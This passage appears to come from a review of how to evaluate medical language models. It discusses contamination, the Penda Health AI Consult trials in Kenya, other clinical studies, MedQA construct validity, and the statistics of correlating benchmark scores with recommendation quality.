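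Even with enrolment removed, the models could still remember trials from their training data, so Fezzi also tested them on 136 trials that the registry first listed as finished or stopped after GPT-5.5's training data ended. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen completed trial above a randomly chosen stopped one, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 84% on the older trials and 65% on the new ones. The new trials were of a somewhat different kind, so memory may not explain the whole drop. Claude Opus 5.5, whose training data ended later, had almost no lead over GPT-5.5 on the trials that only Claude could have seen, but a large lead on those that neither could have seen. Only nine trials in that last group had stopped, so the comparison is weak.

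These figures concern whether a trial was completed, which is very different from knowing which treatment was better. Lack of benefit was the stated reason for only 16% of the stopped trials in Fezzi's full collection. But the models' ability to recognise trials would affect any test that uses published results.

*CT Open* (2026) selects randomized drug trials with no public results before a cutoff date, and builds the test once results come out. A model whose training ended before that date cannot have memorized the results. The drawback is that each set of questions loses this protection when newer models arrive.

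Whether a model's memory of trial results is a flaw depends on the purpose of the test. A doctor should know that rosuvastatin did not prevent atrial fibrillation in the STICS trial, and a model that remembers this will give better advice about the drug. But a test of remembered results resembles an exam. As with a test against guidelines, its scores could correlate with MedQA scores just because both tests draw on the same literature.

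Even on unseen trials, a model can score well without knowing much about the drugs. For example, it may have learned that large trials in some field rarely find a difference. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) includes checks for this. One version of the question withholds the treatment's name, another swaps the treatment and control groups, and a third replaces the drug with an unrelated one, such as the allergy drug loratadine in a trial on heart disease or diabetes. A model that predicts the same benefit for loratadine as for the original drug is not using knowledge of the drug.

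### Average patients and particular ones

A trial's main result is an average, and the best treatment on average may be wrong for many patients. Suppose that treatment A succeeds in 60% of a trial's patients and treatment B in 50%. A succeeds in 80% of the younger half and 40% of the older half, while B succeeds in 50% of each. A model that recommends A to everyone matches the trial's overall result, and its advice would succeed for 60% of patients. A model that recommends A to the younger half and B to the older half would raise that to 65%. If the answer key contains only the overall result, the second model cannot score higher than the first, even though its advice is better.

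Data on individual trial participants can be used to estimate outcomes had a model's recommendations been followed. The evaluator gives the model each participant's details from before treatment, records its recommendation, and then looks at the outcomes of participants who were randomly assigned the treatment it recommended. The inverse probability estimate applies here too, but the trial's designers set the treatment probabilities. Because assignment was random, no hidden trait could have influenced it. In a trial with two equal groups, the probability is 0.5 for everyone, so every matching participant has a weight of 2. With 2,000 participants, about 1,000 would match each model. In the example, the two models disagree about the 1,000 older participants. About 500 of them received each treatment, which gives a good chance of detecting the difference between 40% and 50%.

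Memorization is also less of a problem with this design because, although the overall result may be in the training text, papers rarely list what happened to each participant. Kaul and Khurshid note that participants' data can support conclusions about subgroups, but about individuals only under stronger assumptions, since even a trial shows each person's outcome under only one treatment. The method can compare only the treatments that the trial included, for the kinds of patients it admitted. Trials often exclude people with failing kidneys or several other illnesses, and using a trial's tidy data does not test whether a model can find the same facts in a hospital record.

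## Testing recommendations in live care

Estimates from past records assume that clinicians carry out whatever the model recommends. In practice, a recommendation helps only if the clinician sees it in time, believes it and acts on it, and the patient then does better than under the original plan. Suppose a model has a better idea than the clinician for 20% of patients, the clinician reads 80% of its messages and follows half of those, and the better treatment prevents a bad outcome in one patient in ten. The model then helps 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.8%, of patients. A stronger model with a better idea for 22% of patients would help 0.88%. Keeping the original model but getting clinicians to follow three quarters of the messages they read would help 1.2%.

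Only prospective use can show how large these losses are. Much of the evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, non-physicians who can diagnose and prescribe independently. Penda built OpenAI's GPT-4o into its record system as a tool called AI Consult, which researchers have studied three times.

### Advice on request

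In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians pressed a button to get several paragraphs from the model on possible diagnoses, missing information, tests and treatment. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had asked for this advice. The reviewers rated 99% of the replies as in line with local guidelines, but found an actively harmful recommendation in 7.8%.

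Although 115 replies contained something harmful, only 14 were out of line with guidelines, so at least 101 were both harmful and in line. One reason for this overlap is that "in line" includes replies that reviewers rated as "mostly" so. Another is that the guideline rating covers the whole reply, while one bad suggestion is enough to make a reply harmful. If a reply contains ten suggestions and each has a 0.8% chance of being harmful, 7.7% of replies will contain at least one harmful suggestion. Advice can also follow a guideline but not suit the patient, for example when the model misreads the notes. In one case it read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when it meant "fair general condition".

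The 7.8% is the share of replies that reviewers judged harmful, and follow-up reviews found no patient who had come to harm as a result. Reviewers considered 37 of the 115 harmful replies a major concern and 78 a minor one, and a single reviewer supplied 10 of the 37. When the researchers re-examined the major cases, they found that many were judgment calls and most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. The clinicians' own first drafts raised a safety concern in 37% of visits, so good advice had many problems to correct.

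Much of the good advice had no effect. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits. Often the original plan was fine, but in 362 visits (25%) the clinician kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice from the model. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice and only 22% of the beneficial advice. Inertia may explain part of this difference, because clinicians had to change their plan to follow helpful advice, while a clinician whose mistake the model had endorsed could follow the advice by doing nothing. The review had no comparison group, so it can't show how much better or worse care would have been without the tool.

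### Alerts in the background

The second version of AI Consult automatically checked the record each time the clinician finished an important field, and showed a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which Penda gave this version to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The abstract gives 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579 (20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without).

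A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made errors.

| Type of error | First month | Following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the later period, the tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits. This implies that about 57% of visits without the tool had a treatment error, compared with 49% of visits with it.

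The model was GPT-4o throughout, so its exam scores can't explain why the reduction in treatment errors tripled. During the first month, Penda made the replies faster and adjusted the model's instructions. It then coached clinicians and told each one how often they left a red alert unresolved. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those for whom the program recorded alerts without showing them. The confidence intervals for the two treatment figures overlap, so the true change may be smaller, but the fall in unresolved alerts suggests that much of the change was real.

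Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better (p = 0.23). Only 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour may be a poor guide to the quality of treatment. Those who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), presumably because they got the medicine they wanted.

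OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians on the panel. Those physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained a treatment error (kappa 0.22). They also judged the care only from the notes, which were longer in the AI group, and a more detailed note can make the same care look better.

### A trial that measured outcomes

Later in 2025, a randomized trial at Penda used a patient outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, as its main endpoint. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the second version of AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis or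 death. Family physicians who did not know which group a patient was in judged which cases counted as failures.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the difference was not statistically significant.

Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool in the raw figures, but less often after adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians. The two groups had very different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% of the others, while Pipeline supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the others. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman whether or not clinicians have the tool, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. The adjustment is therefore reasonable,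 but the benefit is weak evidence because it appears only after adjustment and is still not statistically significant. The researchers estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

The trial was too small to detect the benefit that the earlier study suggests. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. If failures instead fell by 13%, in line with the earlier drop in treatment errors, the rate would go from 2.0% to about 1.75%. A trial would need about 45,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even before allowing for differences between clinicians. Even a 13% drop is optimistic, since many patients get worse for reasons unrelated to errors. The result therefore doesn't show that preventing errors is useless to patients.

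As in the earlier study, the notes looked better with the tool. In 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, the AI group had 1.71 times the odds of a higher rating for the treatment plan. But more direct measures of treatment did not improve. Clinicians with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever, or to start treatment in patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involve few patients, but together they suggest that part of the improvement was in the writing rather than the care.

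The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, so poor advice was probably not the main obstacle. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these visits and partly in 57%.

Language models had done well on written cases in the same region. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* describes its Kenyan results as consistent with a study in Rwanda, where models outscored local clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Even so, the trial makes a large short-term benefit from a model's advice unlikely, at least for GPT-4o at Penda. All three Penda studies used GPT-4o, so they can't show whether a model with higher exam scores would have helped more.

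### Judging the notes or the patient

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers who read only the notes reach the same verdict as a doctor who has examined the patient. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers saw 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, which they could revise after receiving feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined each patient separately, provided the actual treatment, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. Because of a software error, the order of the two versions was properly random for only 491 patients, so the ratings come from those patients.

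Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered this share by only 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Missing drugs became slightly less common (down 2.5 points from 38%), but the number of tests with no clinical use rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

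The laboratory findings were also mixed. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more urinary infection and anaemia tests that did. They missed about as many true cases as before. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's, so human review did little to filter out bad advice in this setting.

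Academic physicians reviewed the notes of 59 of these patients. By their ratings, the feedback cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, compared with 4 points by the ratings of the clinic physicians who had examined the same patients. With only 59 patients, chance may explain some of the gap. Much of the disagreement seems to be about the value of better treatment for high blood pressure. The academic physicians had more training and may have been right to value it, but the clinic physicians may have known that a particular patient would not keep to a more aggressive treatment.

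The Nigerian result is a reason to discount the error reductions at Penda, because the Penda raters had only the notes. It also weakens the case for using expert opinion as a reference standard when the experts have not met the patient.

### Few trials followed patients

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the Kenyan trial as one of the first to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes. Most other randomized trials measure only the clinician's answer. For example, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) studied diagnosis in kidney medicine.

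*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that came closer to measuring treatment quality. It used past test results from 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Nine general cardiologists assessed the cases, and each case had one assessment made with help from AMIE, Google's experimental medical model, and one made without it. Subspecialists who did not know which assessments had used AMIE preferred the management plan made with it in 46% of cases and the plan made without it in 30%. They found clinically significant errors in 13% of assessments made with AMIE and 24% of those made without it.

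This is good evidence that a model can improve a cardiologist's plan on paper, but nobody treated a patient according to these plans. Like the academic reviewers in Nigeria, the subspecialists judged the plans without examining any patients. The cardiologists also knew they were in a study and had a case to complete, so they had more reason to read the advice than a clinician with patients waiting.

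### When the patient asks the model

Members of the public also use language models without a clinician. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people read medical scenarios and were randomly assigned to use a language model or their usual sources of information. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, such as treating themselves at home or calling an ambulance. The models did well when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did no better than people using their usual sources. The models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict this failure.

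A researcher who pastes in a whole scenario gives the model every relevant fact, while a person describing symptoms may leave out the important one, or may get good advice and not recognise it. Clinicians know better what to mention, so a model's performance probably drops less when they use it. The study also differs from treatment on real records because the participants did not have the conditions in the scenarios, and they chose where to seek care rather than which drug to take. Still, it shows that a high score for a model working alone does not guarantee that the people who use it will make good decisions.

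### Stages of a live test

A hospital can find many of these problems before a model affects anyone's treatment by testing it in three stages.

| Stage | Main endpoint | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the model reads current records, but the treating clinicians do not see its advice | Share of recommendations that specialists rate as dangerous | The share exceeds a limit set in advance |
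| Supervised use: a clinician revises a plan after seeing the advice, and a senior doctor decides the treatment | Change in the plan's quality, judged by a doctor who has examined the patient | The advice makes plans more dangerous clearly more often than it makes them safer |
| Randomized use: some clinicians or clinics get the model and others do not | An outcome that matters to patients, over a fixed period | An independent board finds excess serious harm or overwhelming evidence of benefit |

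Silent running shows what the model recommends for ordinary patients when it has only what is in the record at the time. Specialists should review a random sample of all its replies, including those with no alert, because a missed danger produces no alert. If they find no dangerous recommendations in n patients, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1% would require reviewing about 300 patients and finding none. Silent running can't show whether clinicians would follow the advice.

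Staff also need a rule for alerts that suggest immediate danger. Korom and colleagues describe a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat who died after seeing a clinician in the group without AI Consult. AI Consult had recorded several red alerts that the clinician could not see. Nobody knows whether showing them would have saved the patient, but a hospital could have a doctor outside the study check the most urgent alerts as they arrive. Researchers should then report how often that doctor stepped in.

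Supervised use can follow the Nigerian design, in which the clinician writes one plan for each patient before seeing the advice and another afterward. The most informative patients are those whose plans became safer or more dangerous after the advice. If the plan became more dangerous for 15 patients and safer for 5, the team should stop, because advice that was equally likely to make a plan safer or more dangerous would produce a split at least that bad only about 2% of the time. Recording which recommendations the clinician accepted shows whether normal use would still need supervision.

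Randomizing individual patients works badly when the same clinician treats both groups, because clinicians learn from the model. At Penda, the share of visits with a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool. They would probably have treated their next patients differently even with the tool switched off. Randomizing by clinician avoids most of this problem, though colleagues in the same clinic may still share what they have learned. Randomizing whole clinics limits that too, but it needs many more patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. The required number grows by a factor of

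1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of patients in each randomized unit and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for a factor of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. With the same ρ and about 580 patients at each of 16 clinics, the factor would be about 4.3. The trial's 9,347 analysed patients would then be worth about 2,200 independent ones, instead of about 6,200. Teams that randomize by clinician should do so separately within each clinic, as Penda did in the earlier study, so that the two groups have a similar mix of clinics.

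Investigators must set the stopping rules before the first patient enrols. In the Kenyan trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend pausing or ending the trial. The trial had no rule for stopping early for benefit, because the tool only advised clinicians. A trial that does allow this needs a strict threshold, because testing at the usual 5% level on five occasions gives a model with no effect about a 14% chance of appearing to work at least once. A common precaution is to stop early for benefit only if p is below 0.001.

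Whether a trial can detect a benefit also depends on which patients it enrolls. Detecting a 15% relative reduction in bad outcomes takes about 32,000 patients per group if 2% of patients do badly, as at Penda, but about 2,600 if 20% do. A hospital testing whether a model's recommendations help patients should therefore start with a condition for which treatment often fails and the choice of treatment strongly affects the outcome.

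## Designing a study that tests whether benchmark scores predict recommendation quality

Testing whether exam scores predict treatment quality requires comparing many models. A live trial can show whether one model helps patients, but few hospitals could run a trial of more than one or two. Giving many models the same benchmark questions and the same patient records, then comparing how the models rank on each, is cheaper. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that hospitals should check benchmarks against their records, and tried it with seven models.

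### Construct validity

Psychologists use "construct" for something that nobody can measure directly, such as depression or intelligence. A test has construct validity if differences in its scores reflect differences in the construct and not in something else. Alaa and colleagues point out that a model's medical knowledge is also a construct. They see no compelling reason to assume that licensing exam questions, which examiners refined over decades by observing human candidates, measure the same thing in a model as in a person.

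They illustrate the kinds of validity with the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire.

| Kind of validity | Question about the depression questionnaire | Question about MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion: scores agree with an outside measure, taken at the same time (concurrent) or later (predictive) | Do answers about suicide predict later attempts? | Do models with higher scores make better decisions about real patients? |
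| Content: the items cover the whole field | Does it ask about every symptom of depression? | Does it cover the decisions that doctors make? |
| Convergent: scores agree with other measures of the same construct | Does it agree with other depression scales? | Does it agree with other tests of medical knowledge? |
| Discriminant: scores don't agree with measures of unrelated constructs | Does it measure more than general ill health? | Does it measure more than general ability? |

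A test can pass on one kind of validity and fail on another. One review found that the depression questionnaire fully covered six of the nine official criteria, partly covered two, and left out agitation. Alaa and colleagues compared MedQA with real clinical notes and found a similar gap, with too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment.

MedQA does worst on discriminant validity, since Kim and Yoon found that its scores correlate at 0.91 with scores on school mathematics. This problem extends beyond medicine. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on "knowledge" tests often agreed as closely with rankings on "reasoning" tests as with rankings on other "knowledge" tests.

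### Seven models on hospital cases

To test criterion validity, Alaa and colleagues labelled the correct answer to each MedQA question as a drug or a diagnosis. They then searched a large academic medical center's records for ten progress notes in which the doctor's assessment and plan named that drug or diagnosis. The table shows each model's accuracy on the questions, its accuracy on the matched cases, and α, its accuracy on cases whose question it had answered correctly. The last column is not in the paper but can be calculated from the other three if every question had the same number of cases.

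| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | Cases after a correct answer (α) | Cases after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Alaa and colleagues argue that α would be close to 1 for a perfectly valid benchmark, and that here it is little better than overall accuracy on the cases. But an α near 1 would mean that a correct answer all but guaranteed success on the matching cases, and most users of benchmarks don't need that much. Comparing α with overall accuracy also hides most of the effect, because overall accuracy includes the cases used to calculate α. JSL MedLlama answered 61% of the questions correctly and got 49% of the matching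 cases right, which contributes 30 percentage points to its overall accuracy of 37%. The other 7 points come from the remaining 39% of cases, so its accuracy on those was only 18%. For five of the seven models, accuracy on the cases was at least 17 points higher after a correct answer than after a wrong one. A correct answer does seem to predict better accuracy on the matching patients, though this may simply be because common drugs and diagnoses are easier in both settings.

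The results for ranking are much weaker. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between the two accuracies as modest, but the rank correlation in their table is −0.04, or 0.12 if GPT-4 is excluded because it often gave no answer to the real notes. With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval around −0.04 runs from about −0.8 to 0.7, so the result is compatible with both Kim and Yoon's 0.59 and no relationship.

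The matching was also loose. A question whose answer is metformin could be paired with any patient whose plan mentioned metformin, including someone who had taken it for years. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that a shared answer may be a poor measure of clinical similarity and present the work as a proof of concept. A full study would need more models, closer matching and a better standard than the doctor's written plan.

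### The protocol

| Step | Choice | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the decision and the patients | One decision with two or three real alternatives, on which doctors differ | Nearly all models recommend the same treatment for nearly all patients |
| 2. Assemble the models | At least 30, weak to strong, from many developers, in frozen versions | Repeating 100 questions at the end gives clearly different scores |
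| 3. Run benchmarks and records | The same instructions, reasoning allowance and tools for both | Some models often refuse, or answer in a form that the marking program can't read |
| 4. Select and cut the records | Patients treated after the models' training data end, with nothing from after the decision | Accuracy at guessing the treatment given drops sharply when the last note is removed |
| 5. Map text to treatments | A fixed list, applied by people who know neither the outcome nor the model | Two people sort the same answers differently, or one model's answers are "unclear" far more often |
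| 6. Score the recommendations | Blinded specialists and patient outcomes, reported separately | A deliberately bad rule scores as well as the better models |
| 7. Correlate | The medical benchmark alone, then together with general ones | The result disappears when one developer's models are left out |

The first step could use the choice between surgery and ablation for patients with early liver cancer who are fit for either. Restricting the study to one decision makes the result less general, but it allows specialists to agree on what a good answer looks like and statisticians to estimate outcomes properly. Before committing to the full study, the team can try five models on 100 records to check that their recommendations differ enough to compare. If the models disagree about only three patients, no later step will show which gives better recommendations.

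The choice of models can change how well benchmark scores appear to predict recommendation quality. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, compared general benchmarks with each other and found that the agreement between one pair ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models they included. They recommend at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range of performance. They also found less agreement among models with neighbouring ranks, and the top three were almost never the same on two benchmarks. A study meant to help hospitals choose among leading models should therefore take at least half of its models from the strong end of that range and report the correlation for that half separately.

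The team can easily freeze the version of an open-weight model by keeping a copy. For a commercial model, the team should request a dated version, run everything within a few weeks, and save all the answers so it can mark them again later.

The team should run the benchmarks itself rather than collect published scores. When Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with another project's, the average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others where models had to write a short answer in an exact form. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both projects. The probable cause of the lower correlation was that only one project had shown the models solved examples. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), which tests search systems, sensibly leaves out any model without a full set of results from a single setting. Equal settings are hard to achieve, however. *ObGynLongBench*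 switched off extended reasoning in the open models because it often overflowed the space for text, but left the commercial models on their default settings. This difference doesn't affect the drop in accuracy within each model, but it could affect the ranking.

### Records the models have not seen

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) checked 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria and found that 49 did nothing about contamination, so their test items may be in models' training data. Hospital records are mostly private, so a model is unlikely to have memorized them. But if the records are from 2022, a model trained in 2026 may draw on later trials of the treatments used, whose results the doctors did not have.

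Using only recent patients avoids this problem but leaves little time for outcomes to appear. If the outcome is two-year survival, the newest patients with complete data started treatment two years ago, before most current models finished training. The team can choose an outcome that appears within 90 days, or save the recommendations now and wait, although by then some of the models will be out of date. Old models are acceptable for testing whether benchmark scores predict treatment quality in general, as long as their scores vary enough.

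The record must also stop at the moment of decision. *ObGynLongBench* removes everything dated after each decision, but dates can be misleading. A note that a doctor began in the morning and finished after the operation may carry the morning's time. Language models can't safely be relied on to sort out the timing. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026), a model that extracted facts from clinical records was 96.1% accurate on whether a drug or event was present but only 62.0% on when events happened. People should check a sample of the shortened records for information from after the decision and for sentences that reveal the plan.

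### Sorting and scoring the answers

The list of treatments needs entries for "more information first" and "none of these", or sorters will force cautious answers into the wrong category. Sorters should see the answers in random order. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an oncologist reviewed a model's answers in random order without seeing the reference labels. But the same oncologist had written those labels, so a different reviewer would have been a better check.

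A language model can do most of the sorting if people have tested it on this task. Zhao and colleagues compared their automated marker with the majority vote of three physicians on 1,296 judgments and found close agreement overall (an F1 score of 0.93), but agreement was weaker on whether a model had applied evidence properly. Good results on another task are not enough. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models as markers and found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on one test and nineteenth on another.

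The study should keep its treatment standards separate, because agreement with a guideline and survival rates measure different things, and an average would hide any conflict between them. This differs from the advice of Perlitz and colleagues, who recommend averaging several reference benchmarks because doing so made their results more stable. Blinded specialists can score every recommendation, while outcomes, estimated with the methods for past records, show whether the recommendations they prefer help patients. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) notes that no benchmark, however well designed, can establish whether a proxy outcome matches the real one.

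### Asking about each patient twice

If a model scores 75% on an exam and 55% on records, the cause could be missing knowledge about these patients' conditions or trouble finding the relevant facts in the records. A paired design separates the two. A doctor who doesn't know the outcome turns each record into an exam-style question, with a paragraph of relevant facts and a list of treatments. Every model answers once from the paragraph and once from the full record, in separate sessions, with the same treatment list and answer key. This matches each question to its own patient, which Alaa and colleagues could not do by searching by drug or diagnosis.

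Each pair of answers has four possible results. Here are two invented models with 1,000 patients each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 500 | 520 |
| Right on the question only | 250 | 60 |
| Right on the record only | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong on both | 200 | 390 |
| Accuracy on questions | 75% | 58% |
| Accuracy on records | 55% | 55% |

The two models are equally accurate on records but fail for different reasons. Model A usually chooses correctly when given the facts but gets 250 patients wrong only when it has to find the facts itself, so better search tools might help it a lot. Model B does almost as well with records as with paragraphs but lacks the medical knowledge, so search tools would do little for it. Overall accuracy on records would not show this difference. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) uses the same four-way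 count for pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. It found that models often gave both notes the same verdict, which the usual accuracy measures had hidden.

The model will have guessed correctly on the question for some of the 250 patients and on the record for some of the 50. The 50 may also include patients for whom the question writer left out something important. The question also gives the model a hint about what matters, because choosing the relevant facts is part of a doctor's skill and the writer has already done it. A second doctor should write a new question for some of the patients to show how much the results depend on the writer.

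*ObGynLongBench* comes close to this design. All 17 models were 8 to 23 percentage points less accurate with the full record than with the key evidence, but their ranking stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (95% interval about 0.5 to 0.9). One exception was Hulu-Med, a medical model that could take in less text than any other model tested. It fell from eighth place to fourteenth.

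With other records, making recommendations may be harder than finding the relevant information. On Zhao and colleagues' laboratory reports, models scored 0.77 on average for identifying the clinical information but 0.16 for formulating recommendations. The scoring was strict, and the reports were much shorter than a pregnancy record, so models had less to search through. A study with both versions of every case could show which step is harder for its own patients' records.

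The paired design can also help explain why MedQA scores fail to predict accuracy on the records. If MedQA scores correlate strongly with accuracy on the questions, but accuracy on the questions correlates weakly with accuracy on the records, then MedQA measures relevant knowledge and the models have trouble using the record. If MedQA scores correlate weakly even with accuracy on the questions, MedQA measures the wrong knowledge for these patients.

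### How many models

A rank correlation from a few models is very imprecise. To find its approximate 95% interval, convert the correlation ρ to

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)),

add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and convert the two ends back. For n models, the standard error is about √((1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3)). With ρ = 0.59 and ten models, z is 0.68 and the standard error is 0.41. The ends are −0.12 and 1.48, which convert back to correlations of −0.12 and 0.90.

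| Models | 95% interval around an observed 0.59 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.12 to 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.16 to 0.83 |
| 30 | 0.26 to 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.43 to 0.71 |

A study of ten models can't rule out that benchmark scores fail to predict recommendation quality, while a study of thirty can rule that out but can't distinguish a weak relationship from a strong one. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) used 15 models for a comparison of this kind and describes that number as enough to tell strong agreement from little or none.

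A correlation is easier to interpret as the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order. Kendall's τ, another measure of agreement, is based on whether the model in each pair with the higher score on one test also has the higher score on the other, as *MedGUIDE* (2025) explains. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a Spearman correlation of 0.59 means that the two tests rank about 71% of pairs in the same order. At 0.3, the share is about 60%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

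The intervals in the table assume that the models are independent, but models from the same developer tend to resemble each other. If 30 models come from ten families and the models in each family behave almost identically, the true interval is close to the one for ten models. Desai and colleagues handled this by resampling whole families to calculate their intervals. Decisions can also be related if they come from the same patient. In *ObGynLongBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 61% of patients' second decisions right when it had been right about their first, and 49% when it had been wrong about their first. The simplest solution is to use one decision per patient.

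### Why outcomes make the relationship look weaker

Random error in either score lowers the correlation between them. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation between models that reflects real differences and not chance. If the true correlation is ρ and the two scores have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, the expected correlation is about

ρ × √(R₁ × R₂).

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.48. Someone who ignored the effect of unreliability would conclude that a good benchmark was mediocre.

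Benchmark scores are usually more reliable than measurements of recommendation quality. If a model answers 80% of MedQA's 1,273 test questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 10²/(10² + 1.1²), or 0.99. The standard error is smaller, about 0.6 points, for models that answer about 95% correctly. But if their true scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the reliability falls to 1²/(1² + 0.6²), or about 0.7. Repeated runs show how much of the error comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) ran 13 of its models on the full test set three times for this reason.

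Patient outcomes are a much less reliable measure than specialists' ratings, because they depend mostly on the illness and on luck. Suppose the share of good recommendations varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a bad recommendation lowers the chance of success by 20 points. The models' success rates then have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 400 patients and both rates near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 points for ratings and outcomes alike. The reliability would be 10²/(10² + 2.5²), or 0.94, for specialists' ratings and 2²/(2² + 2.5²), or 0.39, for outcomes.

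| Effective number of patients per model | Reliability of the outcome score | How a true correlation of 0.8 appears |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 1,600 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 6,400 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

(The last column assumes a benchmark reliability of 0.9.) These are effective sample sizes, so a study would need more records than the numbers shown. In the invented example where 1,000 patients gave an effective sample of 320, an effective sample of 1,600 would take 5,000 records.

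The team can estimate the reliability by splitting the patients at random into two halves, scoring every model on each half, and correlating the two sets of scores. If that correlation is r, the reliability of the full set is 2r/(1 + r), so an r of 0.25 gives 0.4. *BenchBrowser* (2026) uses a similar check on general benchmarks and treats a ranking's agreement with itself as the upper limit on its agreement with anything else.

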